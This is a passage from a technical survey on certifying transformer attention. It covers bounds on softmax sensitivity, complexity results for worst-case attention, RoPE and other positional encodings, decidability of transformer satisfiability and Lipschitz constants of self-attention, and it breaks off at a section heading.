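Ataei takes the opposite view, that softmax is not what makes attention hard to certify. Part of the argument is a limit on how strongly softmax responds to its input. Let d_j be the change in score j. Then:

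total change in the weights ≤ ½ (largest d_j − smallest d_j)

If one score rises by 0.1 and the others stay the same, the absolute changes in the attention weights add up to at most 0.05, however many keys there are.

The proof starts with very small changes d_j in the scores, which change each weight a_j by a_j (d_j − d̄), where d̄ is the average of the d_j under the current weights. The total change in the weights is therefore the weighted average distance of the d_j from d̄, which is at most half their range. Adding up small steps along the straight line between two lists of scores extends the bound to large changes. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, had already proved a factor of ½ for changes in scores and weights measured in the same ℓp norm, for any p ≥ 1. Earlier robustness analyses typically used a factor of 1.

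The cause of the change in scores doesn't matter. If rounding a compressed model's query and key matrices shifts no score by more than 0.01, the shifts span a range of at most 0.02, and the weights change by at most 0.01 in total. This bound covers only the step from scores to weights, and a head's sensitivity to its input vectors can still grow with context length.

Softmax is even more predictable when one key's score exceeds all others by at least γ throughout the domain. That key's weight is then at least 1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−γ)). With n = 100 keys and γ = 10, this bound is about 99.6%.

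For some properties, a verifier can skip softmax. The key with the highest score always gets the highest weight, so Zhang and colleagues certify a head's most-attended key by bounding differences between scores. Suppose a query is a single number q between 1 and 2, and two keys are fixed at 3 and 2. Interval arithmetic bounds the scores 3q and 2q separately, giving 3 to 6 and 2 to 4, and because these intervals overlap, it can't establish which score is higher. But the difference between the scores is q, which is at least 1, so the first key always has the higher score.

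When the keys vary too, the difference is a quadratic polynomial in the perturbations. Polynomial zonotopes represent it exactly, provided no LayerNorm comes before the product. Zhang and colleagues then bound the polynomial by adding the largest value of each term. They tested 160 queries at each of six radii on a small transformer. Their certified rate matched the share of cases in which sampling and attacks found no change in the top key. That share is the most any sound method could certify if the attacks missed nothing. CROWN's rate was about 28 percentage points lower on average, which they attribute to the lost correlations in the query–key product.

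### Fixed queries and listed words

When a head reads from a position whose input does not change, the query is fixed and each score is a linear function of a single key. Ataei shows that the exact worst case can then be computed in polynomial time. The method goes back to Werner Dinkelbach's 1967 work on maximising ratios.

The head's output along a chosen direction is Σ exp(s_j) h_j / Σ exp(s_j), where h_j is the value of token j along that direction. Because the denominator is positive, the output exceeds a number λ exactly when Σ exp(s_j)(h_j − λ) is greater than zero. Each term depends on one token, so the verifier can maximise the terms separately and add the results. The sum of these maxima falls as λ rises and reaches zero when λ equals the worst-case output.

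In the three-key example, the largest terms at λ = 1.2 are 0.8e, −0.2 and −1.2. They add up to 0.77, so some combination of scores gives more than 1.2. At λ = 1.5 the total is 0.5e − 0.5 − 1.5, or −0.64, so no combination gives more than 1.5. The total is zero at λ = 1.364, the same answer as sorting. Unlike sorting, Dinkelbach's method also works when a token's value changes along with its score. It handles boxes and ellipsoids as well as lists of candidates.

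Lists of candidate words remain tractable even when the query varies, because the verifier can fix the query at each of its candidates in turn. The earlier example of twenty words with five synonyms each allows about 3.7 quadrillion sentences, but one head requires only six fixed-query problems, each with 114 candidate keys from the other nineteen words. The result is exact for a head in the first layer. In later layers, attention has already mixed the words, so separate lists no longer describe the possible inputs.

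### Why a varying query is hard

Ataei proves that finding the worst case is NP-hard when the query and a key both vary in boxes, meaning that each coordinate has its own interval. This holds even for a head with only two tokens. The proof translates the maximum-cut problem into attention. That problem asks how to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them, and it has no known polynomial-time solution.

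The translation starts from a matrix Q built from the graph's edges. If the entries of two vectors u and u′ can range from −1 to 1, the largest value of uᵀQu′ is four times the size of the maximum cut. The query token carries u and a second token carries u′. The head's weights set the score between them to uᵀQu′ / T, where T is the sum of the absolute values of Q's entries, and the query's score with itself to 0. The second token has value 1 and the query token has value 0, so the output is the attention weight on the second token, 1 / (1 + exp(−uᵀQu′ / T)).

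This output rises with the score, so its maximum determines the size of the maximum cut. In a triangle, the best division cuts two of the three edges and T is 12, so the highest score is 8/12 and the highest output is 0.66. A fast algorithm that could always determine whether a head's output can reach a given threshold would also solve the maximum-cut problem.

There are always two tokens, and only the vectors get longer as the graph grows. Softmax here only applies an increasing function to one score, so the difficulty comes entirely from the query–key product.

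Approximate answers can also be hard to compute. Ataei considers heads of this kind whose score ranges over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always returns an upper bound within 1/200 of the output's range. Such a bound would estimate the maximum cut to within 3.8%, but Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee better than about 6% unless P = NP.

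| What varies | Exact worst case for one head |
|---|---|
| Scores in a box, values fixed | Found by sorting |
| Keys in boxes or ellipsoids, query fixed | Polynomial time |
| Every token, each from a list | Polynomial time |
| Query and key in boxes | NP-hard with two tokens |
| The same, with a score range of 1.12 to 2 | No polynomial-time bound within 1/200 of the output range, unless P = NP |

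The hardness results show that no efficient method works for every head, but they don't establish whether trained heads are among the hard cases. The results also depend on the shape of the domain. If two tokens vary in balls centred on zero and the values are fixed, a standard matrix calculation gives the largest score. For balls with more keys or varying values, the complexity is an open question. Replacing softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative, allows exact verification by mixed-integer programming but does not remove the query–key product. The obstacle is stronger for inputs of unlimited length, because some questions about them are undecidable.

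### First- and second-order certificates

When the exact worst case takes too much computation, an alternative is a bound with a known error. Ataei classifies certificates by how quickly this error shrinks as the perturbation radius ρ shrinks. A head's output moves roughly in proportion to ρ. The error of a first-order certificate is also proportional to ρ, so the certificate overestimates the movement by about the same fraction at every small radius. The error of a second-order certificate is proportional to ρ², so it becomes a vanishing fraction of the movement as ρ shrinks.

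A two-key head adapted from one of Ataei's proofs shows the difference. The first key depends on a number t between −0.1 and 0.1, with score t/2 and value 1 − 2t. The second key has score 0 and value 0. At t = 0 the output is 0.5. The output is largest at t = −0.1, where the first key's weight of 0.4875 and value of 1.2 give 0.585. A method that bounds weights and values separately combines the value 1.2 with a weight of 0.5125, which occurs only at t = 0.1. Its bound is 0.615, so it overestimates the rise from 0.5 by 35%. If t lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the overestimate is still 29%.

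Ataei's first-order certificate gives the same bound of 0.615. It assigns each key its largest possible value and moves attention from low-value keys to high-value ones, as far as the weight intervals and the ½ bound on softmax allow. It handled a million keys in 1.4 seconds once the score intervals were known. Its error is at most the width of the widest score interval times half the spread of the values.

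To do better, a method has to link the attention weights to the values they multiply. The second-order certificate takes all the token perturbations and attention weights together and introduces a new variable for the product of every pair. The scores and the output, which contain products, are then linear in the new variables. These variables form a matrix that has rank one for any actual input. The rank-one condition is not convex, so the method replaces it with the weaker condition that the matrix is positive semidefinite, which gives a convex problem that a solver can handle.

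The relaxation writes each softmax weight a_j as exp(t_j), where t_j is the score minus the logarithm of softmax's denominator. The condition a_j ≥ exp(t_j) is convex and describes part of a set called the exponential cone, so the relaxation includes it exactly. The opposite inequality isn't convex, so the relaxation replaces the exponential with a chord. If t_j ranges over an interval of width w, the chord is too high by at most w²/8 times the key's largest weight, or about 0.13% of that weight when w = 0.1.

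The relaxation gives the exact worst case for Ataei's version of the two-key head, up to the solver's precision. Ataei proves that the error shrinks at least as fast as ρ² for every head. It shrinks no faster than that on some heads, so no higher order can be guaranteed for this relaxation.

Numerical solvers can also make bounds unsound. In 230 of 60,154 cases from a preliminary run on synthetic heads, the solver returned a supposed upper bound below an output that the relaxation allowed. Ataei therefore uses the solver's result to compute a separate bound that allows for rounding errors and remains valid even if the solver stopped too early.

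### The cost of bounding each operation separately

CROWN and its variants, including the method of Liu and colleagues, bound one operation at a time. Ataei calculates how much this loosens the bound on the curved part of a computation, which is what remains after subtracting the computation's linear approximation at the unperturbed input.

The maximum of x² + y² within distance 1 of the origin is 1. Bounding x² and y² separately gives 1 for each and 2 for the sum, although no point in the disc has both x² = 1 and y² = 1. In general, bounding terms separately gives the sum of their maxima, which can exceed the true maximum of the sum. The variance in LayerNorm is also a sum of squares. For GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 numbers, bounding the variance coordinate by coordinate overestimates its quadratic part by a factor of 767.

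Choosing better slopes doesn't remove this error. In the earlier example of the product xy, both lower planes are off by 1 at the centre of the box, and so is any weighted average of them. Tuning the planes therefore only shifts the error between the corners. The unperturbed input lies at the centre of every operation's box, so the errors there add up.

Ataei tested the prediction on blocks of GPT-2 small by perturbing one token and bounding the curved part of the block's effect on a head in the next block. Over 132 cases, the formula predicted that bounding operations separately would overestimate the maximum by a median factor of 140. At the two smaller radii, CROWN's bounds were between 1.26 and 2.34 times larger than this predicted sum. Between 79% and 92% of the sum came from the MLP's activation function and the products of attention weights and values. The query–key product was not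 the largest source of looseness in these blocks, although it makes the problem hard in theory.

### Tests on GPT-2 small

Ataei also compared the methods on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five short prompts. Each input vector to a head could move within a ball around its actual value, with a radius set as a percentage of the vector's length. The methods bounded the head's output along its normal direction. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the distance the output can actually move.

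| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Second-order certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.39% |
| Fixed | 1% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 2.2% |
| Varying | 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The second-order certificate was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons with each method, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. With a fixed query, CROWN's error was four to five times larger than the certificate's at every radius. With a varying query, the ratio grew from about 8 at a radius of 0.1% to 22 at 1%, which fits the theory that the interaction between query and keys loosens the bounds. The fixed-query errors are measured against exact worst cases. The varying-query errors are measured against the worst case that a search found, so they could be slightly overstated.

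The more precise certificate takes longer to compute. CROWN needed 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case and α-CROWN less than a second, while the certificate took a median of 22 seconds with a varying query and five tokens in view. With thirteen tokens it took 382 seconds, and GPT-2 can read 1,024. Ataei describes a sparser relaxation whose size grows only linearly with the number of keys, but has not measured how much accuracy it loses.

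The certified perturbations are also small. Second-order accuracy is most useful for perturbations up to about 0.4% of a vector's length. At 1%, most heads had several keys competing for attention, a situation in which every method gave loose bounds on synthetic heads. One key provably dominated all the others in only 2 of 6,480 cases. Branch and bound on the scores, with 24 solver runs per head, cut the median error on one prompt at the 1% radius from 8.7% to 2.0%.

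Each certificate covers a single head and applies the perturbation to its input after LayerNorm. It therefore excludes LayerNorm's division, which made earlier bounds on whole models almost useless. The certificate also allows each vector to vary independently, without accounting for the links between vectors that earlier layers create. Ataei names certification through several layers as the first direction for further work.

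## Positional encodings and input length

Without a causal mask or positional information, attention ignores word order, so reordering the input vectors only reorders the outputs in the same way. Transformers therefore add a positional encoding. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) describes three main kinds. Absolute encodings add a vector for each position to the token's embedding, relative encodings adjust scores or keys by distance, and rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys. None of them makes a proof much harder when every token's position is fixed, but proofs become more difficult when positions or the input length can change.

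### Fixed positions

The certificates in the previous sections cover inputs of a fixed length. An additive encoding is then a constant, so in the sum t_i + p_i of token and position vectors, p_i only shifts the centre of the set that the verifier propagates. ALiBi, a relative encoding, subtracts a known amount from each attention score, in proportion to the distance between the two tokens.

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers. At position i, it rotates a pair with frequency θ by iθ radians. With a base constant of 10,000, a common choice, the frequencies run from 1 for the fastest pair to about 1/10,000 for the slowest. When the positions are fixed, the sines and cosines of these angles are constants, so the rotation is linear and needs no relaxation.

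Intervals still lose precision here. Rotating the square in which x and y each lie between −1 and 1 by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2, which each range from about −1.41 to 1.41. The resulting interval box has twice the area of the square. A zonotope represents the rotated square exactly, as e_1(0.71, 0.71) + e_2(−0.71, 0.71).

The loss of precision carries over to the attention scores. Suppose the square contains the possible queries, the key is (1, 0), and RoPE rotates both by 45 degrees because they share a position. Before scaling, the true score is x, which ranges from −1 to 1. The rotated key is (0.71, 0.71), so interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2. In the zonotope, the two e_2 terms cancel, leaving e_1, which has the correct range.

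### One score matrix for each offset

A verifier can also combine the two rotations before it bounds anything. Let R_i be the rotation of the whole vector at position i. Turning back by i steps and forward by j steps is the same as turning by j − i steps, so R_iᵀR_j = R_{j−i}. If δ = i − j is the offset between query and key, then:

- score: s_ij = (R_i q_i) · (R_j k_j) / √d_k = x_iᵀ M_δ x_j / √d_k
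- score matrix: M_δ = W_Q R_{−δ} W_Kᵀ

The score matrix at offset 0 is the ordinary QK circuit, W_Q W_Kᵀ. Every other offset has its own matrix, so a causal head that reads n positions has n of them. A proof that covers all offsets must bound each matrix. If it tabulates the scores of all pairs from a vocabulary of V tokens, the table grows from V² entries to nV².

With an additive encoding, the score expands into a token–token term, which is the same at all positions, and three terms that involve p_i or p_j. This separation suits proofs built by hand, especially when the position terms are small, as they are in the maximum-finding model.

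Treating the angle as another unknown would cover many offsets at once, but only works for pairs that rotate slowly. At a frequency of 0.0001, the cosine stays above 0.995 for the first 1,000 offsets. At a frequency of 1, the cosines for offsets 0 to 3 are 1, 0.54, −0.42 and −0.99, which span nearly the full range from −1 to 1. Checking only the nearest and farthest offsets isn't enough, because these terms oscillate with distance.

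Developers often change the angles after training so that a model can process longer inputs. Position interpolation divides every position by a factor, which changes the score matrix for every offset except 0. When an input exceeds the training length, dynamic NTK scaling changes the base according to the input's length. The same offset then has different matrices at different lengths, so a certificate for one length does not carry over to another.

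### Insertions and deletions

Deleting "to" from "to the movie" moves "the" from second place to first and "movie" from third to second. A ball around the original embeddings does not cover this edit, because it contains only sequences of three vectors and the new sentence has two. Padding the sentence back to three fixes the length but leaves the words shifted, so the ball would have to reach a different vector at every position from the deletion onward.

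The effect of a shift alone depends on the encoding. With RoPE, the shift changes the offset only between a query and a key on opposite sides of the edit. With an additive encoding, it changes the vectors of every query and key after the edit. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a shift changes the scores for almost all parameter values. This is because the change is a quadratic polynomial in the position vectors, and a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero.

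They also shifted all positions in public language models by 16, 64 or 256. In four models with absolute encodings, the largest change in a first-layer score was between 42% and 119% of the largest score. In four RoPE models it was at most 4.4 × 10⁻¹², small enough to be rounding error. A shift of 256 lowered accuracy by up to 52 percentage points with absolute encodings, but changed it by at most 0.03 points with RoPE or ALiBi. In exact arithmetic, a certificate for a RoPE model therefore remains valid if the whole input starts at a later position. Inserting a word, however, shifts the later tokens and also lets them attend to the new word.

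A certificate that covers edits needs a set of strings as its domain. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) defines this set by a list of transformations, each with rules for what it matches and what replaces the match, and a limit on how often it applies. If the list allows up to one deletion of "to" or "the" and up to one replacement of "movie" by "movies" or "film", "to the movie" has nine versions, including the original.

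The verifier ARC-Tran records a word's original position j and its new position i separately and represents the word as t_j + p_i. After "to" is deleted, "the" becomes t_2 + p_1. A verifier that added the positional encodings before the deletion would wrongly use t_2 + p_2.

To avoid running every version, ARC-Tran works from left to right and merges versions that have reached the same point after the same transformations. It keeps one interval for each number in their internal state. This suits recurrent networks, in which each state depends only on the previous one. But attention uses all earlier keys, and with separate intervals for these keys, the number of transformations is lost. Suppose only one word of "A B" may be replaced by its synonym, "a" or "b". The intervals that cover "a B" and "A b" also cover "a b", which requires two replacements.

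ARC-Tran therefore rewrites a one-layer head as a running average. With s_i for the score of key i and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), it starts from g_1 = s_1 and f_1 = v_1 and computes:

- f_i = σ(s_i − g_{i−1}) v_i + σ(g_{i−1} − s_i) f_{i−1}
- g_i = log(exp(g_{i−1}) + exp(s_i))

Here g_i is the logarithm of the total weight so far and f_i is the average so far. If three keys have equal scores, the second enters with weight 1/2 and the third with weight 1/3, which gives the plain average of the three values. The last f_i equals the softmax output exactly, and each step depends only on the previous one.

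The experiment used film reviews and a one-layer model with two heads and no LayerNorm. The domain allowed up to two word duplications and two synonym substitutions. The last column gives the share of sentences for which the model answered correctly on every version, found by running them all.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Correct on every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.9% | 9.1% | 63.3% |
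| With randomly edited sentences | 80.5% | 9.0% | 67.3% |
| With adversarial edits (HotFlip) | 79.8% | 14.2% | 71.2% |
| With ARC-Tran in the training loop | 79.2% | 64.8% | 72.7% |

For the normally trained model, the verifier certified only about a seventh of the sentences that were robust. The certified share came close to the true share only after training had adapted the model to the verifier. A compressed model usually comes from a parent trained without a verifier, and these bounds are weakest for models trained that way.

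### Inputs of unlimited length

Some properties concern inputs of every length, for example, that a model accepts a document only if a permitted value follows each key. Checking this property means determining whether the model accepts any document that violates it. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the underlying satisfiability problem in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*. The problem is to decide whether a given transformer, which accepts or rejects each input, accepts at least one.

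Deciding whether two models give the same answer on every input is at least as hard as the satisfiability problem. A model accepts some input exactly when it differs from a model that rejects everything, so an algorithm that could always decide agreement could also decide satisfiability.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved the problem undecidable (no algorithm always gives the right answer) for a class of encoder transformers. In these transformers, the positional embedding contains the position i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i. A small ReLU network turns query–key products into attention scores. Attention uses hardmax, which divides all the weight equally among the highest-scoring keys.

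The proof uses a puzzle where the goal is to fill a triangle with tiles, one in the first row, two in the second and so on, so that neighbouring tiles match and given tiles appear at the start and the end. No algorithm can always determine whether there is a triangle that can be filled this way, because the rows can record the successive states of a computer program, and a finished tiling means that the program halts.

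The input to the transformer lists the tiles row by row. If the tile at position k is in row i, counting rows from 0, its right-hand neighbour is at k + 1 and the tile below it is at k + i + 1. In a triangle of six tiles, for example, the tile at position 2 starts row 1, and the tile below it is at position 4.

The first two layers recover each tile's row and column from the sums in the positional embedding. In the third layer, separate heads attend to the previous tile, the next tile and the tile below, and ReLU networks check whether the tiles match. The fourth layer combines the checks. The transformer accepts an input exactly when it is a valid tiling, so an algorithm that decides satisfiability (whether the transformer accepts any input) would also decide whether a valid tiling exists.

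The result still holds if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with input length, because every value in the construction grows at most polynomially with length. Bounding the length or fixing the number of bits makes the problem decidable.

| Restriction | Positional encoding | Attention | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Position and sum of positions | Hardmax | Undecidable |
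| Logarithmic precision | Position and sum of positions | Hardmax | Undecidable |
| At most n tokens | Any computable | Any computable | Decidable, in NP or NEXPTIME |
| Fixed-width arithmetic | Additive and periodic | Softmax or hardmax | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed-width arithmetic | Any | Softmax or hardmax | Decidable, and NEXPTIME-hard with hardmax |

A problem is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and in NEXPTIME if it can do so in exponential time. When input length is limited to n, a solution is an input the model accepts, and the algorithm checks it by running the model. The complexity depends on whether n is written in binary or unary. In binary, a limit of a million takes only 20 digits, so the input can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem, and the problem is in NEXPTIME. In unary, n is written as a row of n marks,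 and the problem is in NP. Each version is complete for its class, meaning as hard as any problem in it, for any family of models that includes the undecidable one above.

With fixed-width arithmetic, a model can distinguish only a limited number of situations. Any sufficiently long accepted input therefore contains a stretch that can be removed without changing the answer. The length of this stretch must be a multiple of the positional encoding's period, so that the remaining tokens keep their positional vectors. Repeated cuts shorten the input to at most exponential length, and an algorithm can guess and check an input of that length. The result covers quantised models and any parent model that runs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

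### Softmax, hard attention and fixed precision

The hardness proofs above use hardmax and do not settle the softmax case. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved that satisfiability is also undecidable for two-layer softmax transformers without positional encodings or masking. These models ignore word order, so the proof relies on counting.

If all scores are equal, softmax averages over the input. Suppose an input has two a's, three b's and an end marker, six tokens in all. One layer computes the share of a's, 2/6. A ReLU network keeps this number at the b positions and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. Averaging again gives (3 × 2/6)/6 = 6/36, the product of the two counts divided by the squared length.

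With such products, a transformer can test whether its token counts solve a system of polynomial equations. Deciding whether such equations have whole-number solutions is Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) notes that the one-layer softmax case remains open.

This construction needs precision that grows with the input. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied transformers with unique hard attention, where each head attends to a single position and breaks ties by taking either the leftmost or the rightmost. Masking is the only source of positional information in these models. They proved that satisfiability and the equivalence of two such models are decidable but EXPSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory.

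The difficulty comes from small models that accept only very long inputs. In an input such as 0000a#0001b#0010a#, binary numbers label the letters, and at each # a head can attend to the previous # and check that the number has risen by one. Bergsträßer and colleagues stack such rows into a tiling, where a head finds the neighbouring tile by attending to the latest position with the same number. For each n, this gives a model whose size is polynomial in n but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2^n) tokens, which is about 4.3 billion for n = 5.

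Satisfiability is easier, in NEXPTIME, for models that attend only to earlier positions and break every tie by choosing the leftmost one. The EXPSPACE-hardness result does not automatically extend to fixed-precision softmax transformers, because they are less expressive than transformers with unique hard attention.

Verification remains hard even for small transformers with bounded input length. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* considers finite-precision transformers with two causal layers and one head per layer. Proving that such a model never gives a particular output on bounded-length inputs that a given finite automaton accepts is co-NP-complete, so a short proof is unlikely to exist in every case. The paper also gives a tractable case, in which all layers but the last attend only to a short local window and the last layer has a single head that reads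 the whole input. Exact certification then takes time polynomial in the input's length but exponential in the number of tokens that can influence one position before the last layer.

### When checking short inputs is enough

If any disagreement between two models of a given size must appear on some input of length at most N, then showing that they agree on all inputs up to length N proves that they agree on every input. Researchers study this N in work on length generalisation, which is about when a model trained on short inputs also works on long ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues that a computable N exists for a class of models exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two models in the class are equivalent.

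C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs count earlier positions with a given property and compare weighted sums of the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether a string has more a's than b's. The language matches the expressive power of transformers with fixed precision outside attention and logarithmic precision inside it. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that plain C-RASP applies to models without positional encodings, and a variant applies to models with absolute positional encodings.

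Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can find a length N for every pair of C-RASP programs such that agreement on all strings up to N guarantees agreement on longer ones. This is true even for programs with two layers of counting. Testing up to a computed length therefore cannot prove agreement for this class.

For fixed-precision transformers, N exists and is exponential in the size of the program. These models match a restricted language, C-RASP₊, which can compare a count with a constant but cannot subtract one count from another. The exponential growth is unavoidable. A program that accepts strings with at least a million a's is short, because the number takes only 20 binary digits, but on every string of fewer than a million letters it gives the same answer as a program that rejects everything.

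The string that separates these two programs is long but has a short description, "a, a million times". Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, proved that if two C-RASP₊ programs differ, they differ on a string whose description, with repetitions written as binary numbers, has length polynomial in the size of the programs. This reduces the number of strings to check from doubly exponential to exponential, which is still far too many to verify a language model.

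The result also explains a failure in training. A program that accepts strings with an even number of a's, up to k, grows polynomially with k, so learning it may require exponentially many examples. In experiments with k = 50, transformers failed to generalise to longer strings. A program that only checks for more than k a's grows with the number of digits in k, and models generalised much better on it. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) leaves open whether a useful class between C-RASP₊ and full C-RASP has manageable bounds.

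### The base and precision of RoPE

Finite precision also affects RoPE directly. Liu (2026), in *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation*, derives three limits on the base for a model with N layers and a context of L tokens:

- no repetition: base > L / 2π
- coherence: base ≥ L / arccos(ε^(1/N))
- precision: base < 1 / machine epsilon

All three limits concern the slowest-rotating pair. With a base of 10,000, this pair completes a full turn after about 62,800 tokens, and its angle then repeats. The coherence limit requires the cosine of its angle at the far end of the context, multiplied across the layers, to stay above a threshold ε, which is 0.95 in the table. Machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next larger number a format can store, is about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic, which limits the base to about 8.4 million.

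| Model | Layers | Context | Base | Lowest base for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 32 | 4k | 10,000 | 72,394 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 32 | 8k | 500,000 | 144,785 |
| Mistral-v0.2 | 32 | 32k | 1,000,000 | 579,145 |
| Hypothetical | 96 | 1M | none | 32,086,169 |

For the hypothetical model, the lowest base for coherence exceeds the precision limit, so no base meets both conditions.

Liu presents the lower limits as necessary but not sufficient, so meeting them certifies nothing about a model's outputs. They are necessary only for the chosen standard of coherence, since LLaMA-2-7B falls well below the coherence limit and still works at its trained length. Liu's explanation is that the model loses positional information gradually, and ordinary benchmarks can miss the loss. Multiplying the cosines across layers assumes that the layers act roughly independently, which Liu does not prove.

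The precision limit is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, it would cap the base at 128 for BF16, a common 16-bit format. Every base in the table is higher than that, so the limit is plausible only if the model computes its angles in higher precision. Second, floating-point numbers are much denser near 0 than near 1, so the sine of a tiny angle can remain distinguishable from 0 after its cosine has rounded to 1. When that happens, the positional information is not lost.

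A certificate would instead bound the effect of rounding on the scores. If rounding changes the relative rotation of query and key by at most η radians for every pair, the score changes by at most η|q||k|/√d_k, because turning a vector by η moves it by at most η times its length. If q and k have length 10 and d_k = 64 entries each, η = 0.001 changes the score by at most 0.0125. The ½ bound on softmax then limits the total change in the attention weights to 0.0125.

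## How much attention can amplify a small change

A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. A number L is a Lipschitz bound for a function f if:

- |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L |x − x′|

The smallest L that works for every pair of inputs is the global Lipschitz constant. A local constant only has to work for pairs in a stated region, such as a ball around one input. Either constant can be used to turn a margin into a certificate and to bound how much later layers can amplify an error that compression introduces in an earlier one.

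### From a constant to a certified radius

If the vector of logits moves a Euclidean distance d, the gap between two logits shrinks by at most √2 × d. The worst case is that one falls and the other rises by the same amount. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain, the answer therefore cannot change within this distance of the input:

- certified radius = margin / (√2 L)

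With top logits of 5 and 2 and a Lipschitz constant L of 10, the certified radius is 3/(10√2), or about 0.21. Dividing every logit by 10 would lower L to 1 but also lower the margin to 0.3, leaving the radius unchanged. A small Lipschitz constant is therefore useful only if the margins stay large.

A local constant usually gives a larger radius than a global one, but it must bound the slope over the whole region, not just at the input. For example, if the margin is 4 − x², there is no global constant because the slope keeps getting steeper as x grows. At x = 1 the margin is 3 and the slope is 2 in magnitude, which suggests a radius of 1.5, but the margin reaches zero at x = 2, a distance of only 1. Between 0.2 and 1.8 the steepest slope is 3.6, and 3/3.6 is about 0.83. This proves a radius of 0.8, since the bound on the slope only covers inputs within 0.8 of x = 1. The √2 factor isn't needed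 here because the constant applies to the margin itself.

### Why attention has no global constant

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1, so a network built from linear layers and ReLUs has a global constant. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no global constant.

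The argument works even when each token is a single number and each score is the product of two tokens. Take the tokens 0, s and −s. The first token's scores are all 0, so each weight is 1/3 and its output is 0. If the first token moves slightly away from 0, attention shifts towards s or −s, and the output changes at a rate of 2s²/3 + 1/3. This rate is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, so no constant bounds it for every s. The term 2s²/3 is the variance of the three tokens, and in general the rate grows with the spread of the tokens.

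This growth comes from the tokens' size, s, which affects the output through both the scores and the values. If the first token moves by t, one score rises by ts and another falls by ts, and the half-range bound on softmax limits the total change in the weights to ts. The weights multiply values as large as s, so the output can move by about ts². Softmax does not cause the growth, since its Lipschitz constant is ½ for any number of keys.

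Kim and colleagues also proposed a replacement, L2 attention, in which the score is the negative squared distance between query and key, and both are computed with the same matrix. L2 attention has a global Lipschitz constant that grows no faster than √n log n for n tokens. It requires training a new model, so it does not help certify an existing one.

### How the constant grows with length

Attention does have a constant if its input vectors cannot exceed some length R. Normalisation layers impose such a limit in practice. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved the following bound for one head and n tokens:

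- L ≤ √3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)

Here ‖V‖ is the spectral norm of the value matrix, and ‖A‖ is the spectral norm of the query–key matrix divided by √d_k. Using a hundred times as many tokens raises the bound about tenfold. A nearly identical bound holds with a causal mask.

The growth with √n comes from many positions attending to the same token. If 100 positions all put their full attention on one token and V leaves vectors unchanged, moving that token by 0.01 moves all 100 outputs by 0.01. The Euclidean length of the combined change is 0.01 × √100, or 0.1. Softmax's fixed constant still holds, because it applies to each position's weights separately. If we measure only the largest change at any one position, the growth disappears, and the derivative formula used by Castin and colleagues gives at most ‖V‖(1 + 2‖A‖R²) for every n.

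Castin and colleagues showed that the constant can actually grow with the square root of n. When V is the identity, it is at least √(n − 1)/2 for every n up to 1 + exp(2γR²), where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. They estimate γR² at 100 to 1,000 in pretrained BERT and GPT-2, so the range extends beyond 10⁸⁶ tokens.

For even longer inputs, another bound does not depend on n at all:

- L ≤ ‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) exp(2‖A‖R²)

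If ‖V‖, ‖A‖ and R are all 1, this bound is 29.6, which is tighter than the first bound for sequences longer than 58 tokens. Doubling R raises it to about 38,750, and it is then tighter only beyond about 7.7 million tokens.

Castin and colleagues also measured local Lipschitz constants on text of up to 100 tokens. In BERT, the constants grew roughly like n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, so sixteen times as many tokens doubled the constant. On inputs built to be sensitive, they grew like √n, so the same increase would quadruple the constant. In pretrained GPT-2, the growth on text was sometimes faster than √n, apparently because the magnitude of the vectors after LayerNorm varied with the length of the text. The measurements cover only sampled inputs, so the true worst case could be higher.

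LayerNorm keeps R finite, but it has no useful Lipschitz constant itself because its divisor can be arbitrarily close to zero, as Brau and colleagues point out.

### Bounds that use the attention pattern

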